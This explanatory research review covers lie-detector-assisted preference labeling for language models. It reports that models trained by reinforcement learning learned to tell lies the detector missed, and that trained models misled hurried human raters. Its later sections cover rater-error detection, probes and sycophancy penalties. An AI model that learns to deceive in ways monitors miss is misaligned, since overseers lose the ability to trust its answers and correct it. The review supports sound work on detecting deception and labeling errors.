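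With reinforcement learning, the result depended heavily on the detector. When the detector caught 95% of lies during labeling, the trained model gave deceptive answers to 8% of a sample of prompts. When it caught 57%, the model gave deceptive answers to 93%. Deception rose above 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies, and most of those lies escaped the detector used in training. The overall balance of the labels can't explain this rise, because even at a catch rate of 60%, only 36% of labels favor the lie. The reward model had partly learned which lies went undetected, and reinforcement learning favored them.

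With DPO, the deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates. It was 15% for a model trained with a detector that caught 82% of lies. However, the original Llama model already gave deceptive answers to about 22% of the prompts, so a rate just below 25% shows only that training didn't make the model much worse. Small differences between low rates are also uncertain because GPT-4o judged the answers, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

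Three factors had the most influence on the outcome:

- **The share of lies the detector catches.** Cundy and Gleave recommend more than 90% on the kind of data that the developer will label.
- **How much the model explores.** DPO learns only from stored answers, while reinforcement learning also tries new ones.
- **The penalty for drifting from the starting model.** With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception in reinforcement learning close to zero. With a weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

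The reward model's accuracy also mattered. When the researchers gave a reward model the exact rewards instead of the noisy preferences, the detector had to catch more lies before training produced an honest model. This is worrying for the method because a reward model that learns better from its data may also learn more about which lies the detector misses.

Many of the trained models' lies scored below the cut-off but well above truthful answers, so a lower cut-off would have detected them, though with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave advise developers to keep a separate monitor out of the labeling process and use it to check the finished model.

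### The cost in expert labels

Training the detector takes few expert labels, but reviewing the answers it flags can take many more. In the main experiment, half of roughly 120,000 answers were lies. A detector that catches 80% of the lies and falsely flags 1% of the truthful answers would send 48,600 answers to experts. Finding enough lies to train the detector takes about 6,000 more expert labels, so experts would review about 46% of the answers in total.

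Checking the same number of answers at random would catch about 46% of the lies. By Cundy and Gleave's formula, a lie would then score 2 − 3 × 0.455, or about 0.6, on average, compared with −0.4 when the detector chooses which answers to check. (The paper prints a lower figure for random checking than its formula gives.) A truthful answer scores 1, so in this case random checking is enough to make lies score lower on average than truthful answers.

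The detector is much more useful when lies are rare. Suppose only 10% of the answers are lies, and the developer trains a detector on only 300 of them. It catches 80% of lies and falsely flags 5% of truthful answers. Training it takes about 3,000 expert labels. Experts then check the 9,600 lies and 5,400 truthful answers it flags, for a total of 18,000 labels. Spending all 18,000 on random checks would catch only 15% of the lies, and a lie would earn 1.55 points on average, more than a truthful answer.

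A variant called SOLiD-Defer gives every flagged answer a low reward without asking an expert, which would have avoided all 48,600 reviews in the main experiment. But without expert review, every false alarm penalizes a truthful answer. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary tests, as the detector's catch rate rose to about 90% of lies, deception fell as usual, but it increased at higher catch rates, where false alarms were more common.

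### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and on Qwen models. They measured undetected deception, the share of all answers that were deceptive and missed by the detector at a fixed cut-off. With a detector that caught 99% of lies during labeling, the rate fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. Among the Llama models, the decline with model size was reliable only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies.

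Larger models improved the results even when the share of lies caught was held constant, so better detectors don't fully explain the improvement. When detectors caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap raters' preference for undetected lies. The larger language models seem to have made up for this by being more honest before reinforcement learning began, and the training kept each model close to its starting point. Size might help less if a developer began with a deceptive model or let it change more during training.

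Removing the expert raters did little harm in these tests. SOLiD-Defer and the standard method both led to roughly 10–20% undetected deception when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. The results were noisier at lower catch rates.

The detector's main weakness was false alarms on unfamiliar data. When its training examples also came from DolusChat, it falsely flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers at a 90% catch rate in models above 1 billion parameters. When they came from another dataset about lying under pressure, the false alarm rate exceeded 30% for the Qwen models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's detector, after training on answers by other models, also falsely flagged more than half of Llama's own truthful answers at high catch rates.

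These rates matter even more when lies are rare. Among 10,000 answers with 500 lies, a detector that catches 90% of lies flags 450 of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags 95 truthful answers, so 83% of the answers the experts check are lies. At a 30% rate, it flags 2,850 truthful answers, and the share falls to 14%.

Both studies make the task easier than real preference labeling. Every pair contains one lie and one truthful answer, while a real pair might contain two truthful answers or two with small mistakes. The lies also contradict text in the prompt, so another language model could find many of them by comparing the answer with the prompt. GPT-4o found lies this way when it judged the final answers, but neither study tested whether such a judge could choose which labels to review as well as the probe does.

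### A lying model and a mistaken rater

A lie detector detects a problem in the answer, but a label can be wrong for reasons unrelated to lying. The table shows examples about the capital of Pennsylvania, which is Harrisburg, and assumes a perfect lie detector and a perfect readout of what the model represents as true.

| What happens | Does the lie detector flag it? | Does the truth readout disagree with the label? |
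|---|---|---|
| The model represents Harrisburg as the capital but answers Philadelphia, and the rater approves | Yes | Yes |
| The model answers Harrisburg, and the rater marks this as wrong | No | Yes |
| The model and the rater both think the capital is Philadelphia | No | No |
| Both answers say Harrisburg, and the rater picks the worse one because it is longer | No | No |

The rater is honestly mistaken in all four cases, but the model lies in only one. A lie detector can find rater errors that a lying model causes. Comparing a truth readout with the labels can also find errors that raters make on their own, except those the model shares.

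A model can also mislead people without doing anything a lie detector would flag as a lie. That may be why the probe in Wen and colleagues' experiment with hurried judges barely distinguished good programs from bad ones.

In that experiment, the raters mostly showed no signs of doubt or carelessness when they made such errors, so developers who reviewed only hesitant or hasty labels would have missed many of them. On questions about passages, the raters approved more wrong answers with complete confidence after the model's training than before, and they used the full three minutes in both cases. On programs, they spent slightly longer than before, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

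### When a probe disagrees with the label

A developer can also train a probe to predict which answer people prefer, then review the pairs where its prediction differs from the label. This method needs no examples of lies and is meant to find raters' mistakes rather than models' lies. It works only if the probe is accurate enough for those differences to be informative.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) found that a linear probe on a 2.6-billion-parameter model picked the answer people preferred in about 61% of new pairs. Reviewing every disagreement would mean checking 39% of the data. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the probe is equally accurate on correctly and incorrectly labeled pairs, it would have to be right on about 64% of pairs to agree with 61% of the labels. It would flag 390 labels, of which about 64 (16%) would be wrong, compared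 with 10% in a random sample, so it would make review only slightly more efficient. It would do worse if it had learned the raters' systematic errors from its training labels.

Probes may be more useful for checking AI raters. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) studied 64 open models acting as judges and found that a small probe on a judge's activations could agree with human labels when the judge's own verdict didn't. The gain was clear on pairs designed to fool the judge, but largely disappeared on tasks where the judge followed a scoring guide and superficial features predicted the human labels less strongly. The study used human labels as the standard, so it shows that a probe can reveal an AI judge's mistakes but doesn't test whether one can reveal a person's.

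### Statistical tests for wrong labels

Researchers outside AI alignment have long looked for wrong labels by checking which ones a trained model predicts poorly. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes such methods as giving each label a trust score. The simplest gives low scores to labels with a high loss, meaning the model assigned them a low probability. Another, area under the margin, averages how strongly the model favors the given label at several points during training. A label gets a low score if the model favors a different label for most of training.

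The best-known method comes from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt and Jiang, 2019). To apply it to preference data, a developer would first train models to predict whether raters prefer answer A or answer B, using each model only on pairs it hasn't trained on. The threshold for B is the average probability the models give B on pairs where the rater chose B. If that threshold is 0.7 and the model gives B a probability of 0.75 on a pair where the rater chose A, the method flags that label as a likely error.

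Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labeling error depends only on the correct label. In preference data, which answer is called A is usually arbitrary, so this means assuming that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled. Systematic errors violate that assumption by definition. *CleanRM* (2026) makes a similar objection to standard methods for noisy preferences. Raters rarely disagree about an answer that plainly ignores an instruction, but those who value emotional support may choose a comforting answer over a better one.

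An audit of RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, suggests how many wrong labels a model can learn to reproduce. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed every document and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The error rate was 1.5% for résumés but 31.3% for letters.

The best reported model agrees with 98.8% of the test labels. If the test set has the same error rate as the whole collection, checking the 1.2% where the model disagrees would find at most 11% of the wrong labels, because the model reproduces the rest. Accurately predicting a label is therefore no evidence that the label is right. The model may have learned some of the wrong labels from copies, since about 35% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

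Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, tried to find errors that a model has already learned. For each item, they computed the gradient, which shows how each of the model's weights would have to change to fit the label better. They looked at which weights would change most, ignoring the size of the overall change. They flagged the label if this pattern fitted another category better once they switched the label to that category.

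On two sets of images with human labels, the models had learned at least 99% of the wrong labels, so comparing their predictions with the labels found at most 1% of the errors. The gradient test found between 31% and 72% of them, and at least 94% of the labels it flagged were wrong. The test was less accurate on text, with an average AUROC of 0.72, though other methods that used only the finished model scored no higher than 0.58.

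Li and colleagues also compared random errors with errors that followed a pattern. On a set of images in 100 categories, confident learning had an AUROC of 0.994 when 20% of labels were wrong at random and 0.967 when 60% were. When they moved 40% of the labels in each category to one similar category, confident learning scored 0.691 and the gradient test scored 0.935. Such errors are still easier to find than an error that all raters make, because 60% of the labels in each category were correct. If raters had mislabeled every picture of a certain kind, no correctly labeled examples of that kind would remain for comparison.

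Tests on preference data often leave out systematic rater errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows what it calls a standard protocol, which swaps the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen pairs. Success on that test is weak evidence that a method can handle raters who consistently favor flattery.

The number of flags is also a poor measure of how many labels are wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), confident learning software flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer. Some of this difference may come from comparisons that are close or depend on taste, where the model's prediction is no more correct than the rater's choice. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*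 (2021) treats its flags as possible errors and has people check them.

### Looking for a known bias

If a developer already suspects a particular bias, a probe can look for it directly. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a reward model's activations to recognize sycophantic answers. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward:

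New reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

where λ controls the size of the penalty. Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 3.0 and a sycophancy score of 2, while a candid one has a reward of 2.6 and a score of −1. The reward model prefers the flattering answer, but with λ at 0.2 the new rewards are 2.6 and 2.8, so the candid answer wins.

Papadatos and Freedman tested the penalty by asking a model for feedback on 300 poems. They measured how much more often the feedback became positive when the user claimed to like the poem than when they claimed to dislike it. As they chose the best answer from larger sets, of up to 32 answers, this gap grew when they selected by the original reward and shrank when they selected by the new one.

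The method corrects the reward but doesn't flag labels. A developer could adapt it by running the probe on stored pairs and reviewing those where the rater chose the much more sycophantic answer, but Papadatos and Freedman didn't test this. This would target raters who honestly prefer agreement, whether or not the model was lying. It would also flag some correct labels, because the answer that agrees with the user is sometimes correct.

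Another approach is to examine what a model has learned from feedback. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained small models to write positive film reviews, with rewards based on people's ratings of individual words. They then used probes to estimate how positively each model's activations represented each word. Raters had scored "precious" at 2.7, but the probe on one model estimated −0.81.

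A mismatch like this could mean that the model processed the feedback incorrectly or that the probe was inaccurate. In all three models, the estimates for individual words correlated only weakly with the raters' scores, though they had the correct sign for 76–92% of words. In models trained on other tasks, probes that only had to separate positive from negative feedback were at least 99.8% accurate, but the examples were written to contrast sharply.

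These probes compare what a model learned with the feedback it received, so they would show no mismatch if the model had learned the raters' errors perfectly. They aren't designed to detect lies or mistaken raters, but they could still help if they showed that a model associates a feature such as flattery with approval. A developer would then know which labels to review.
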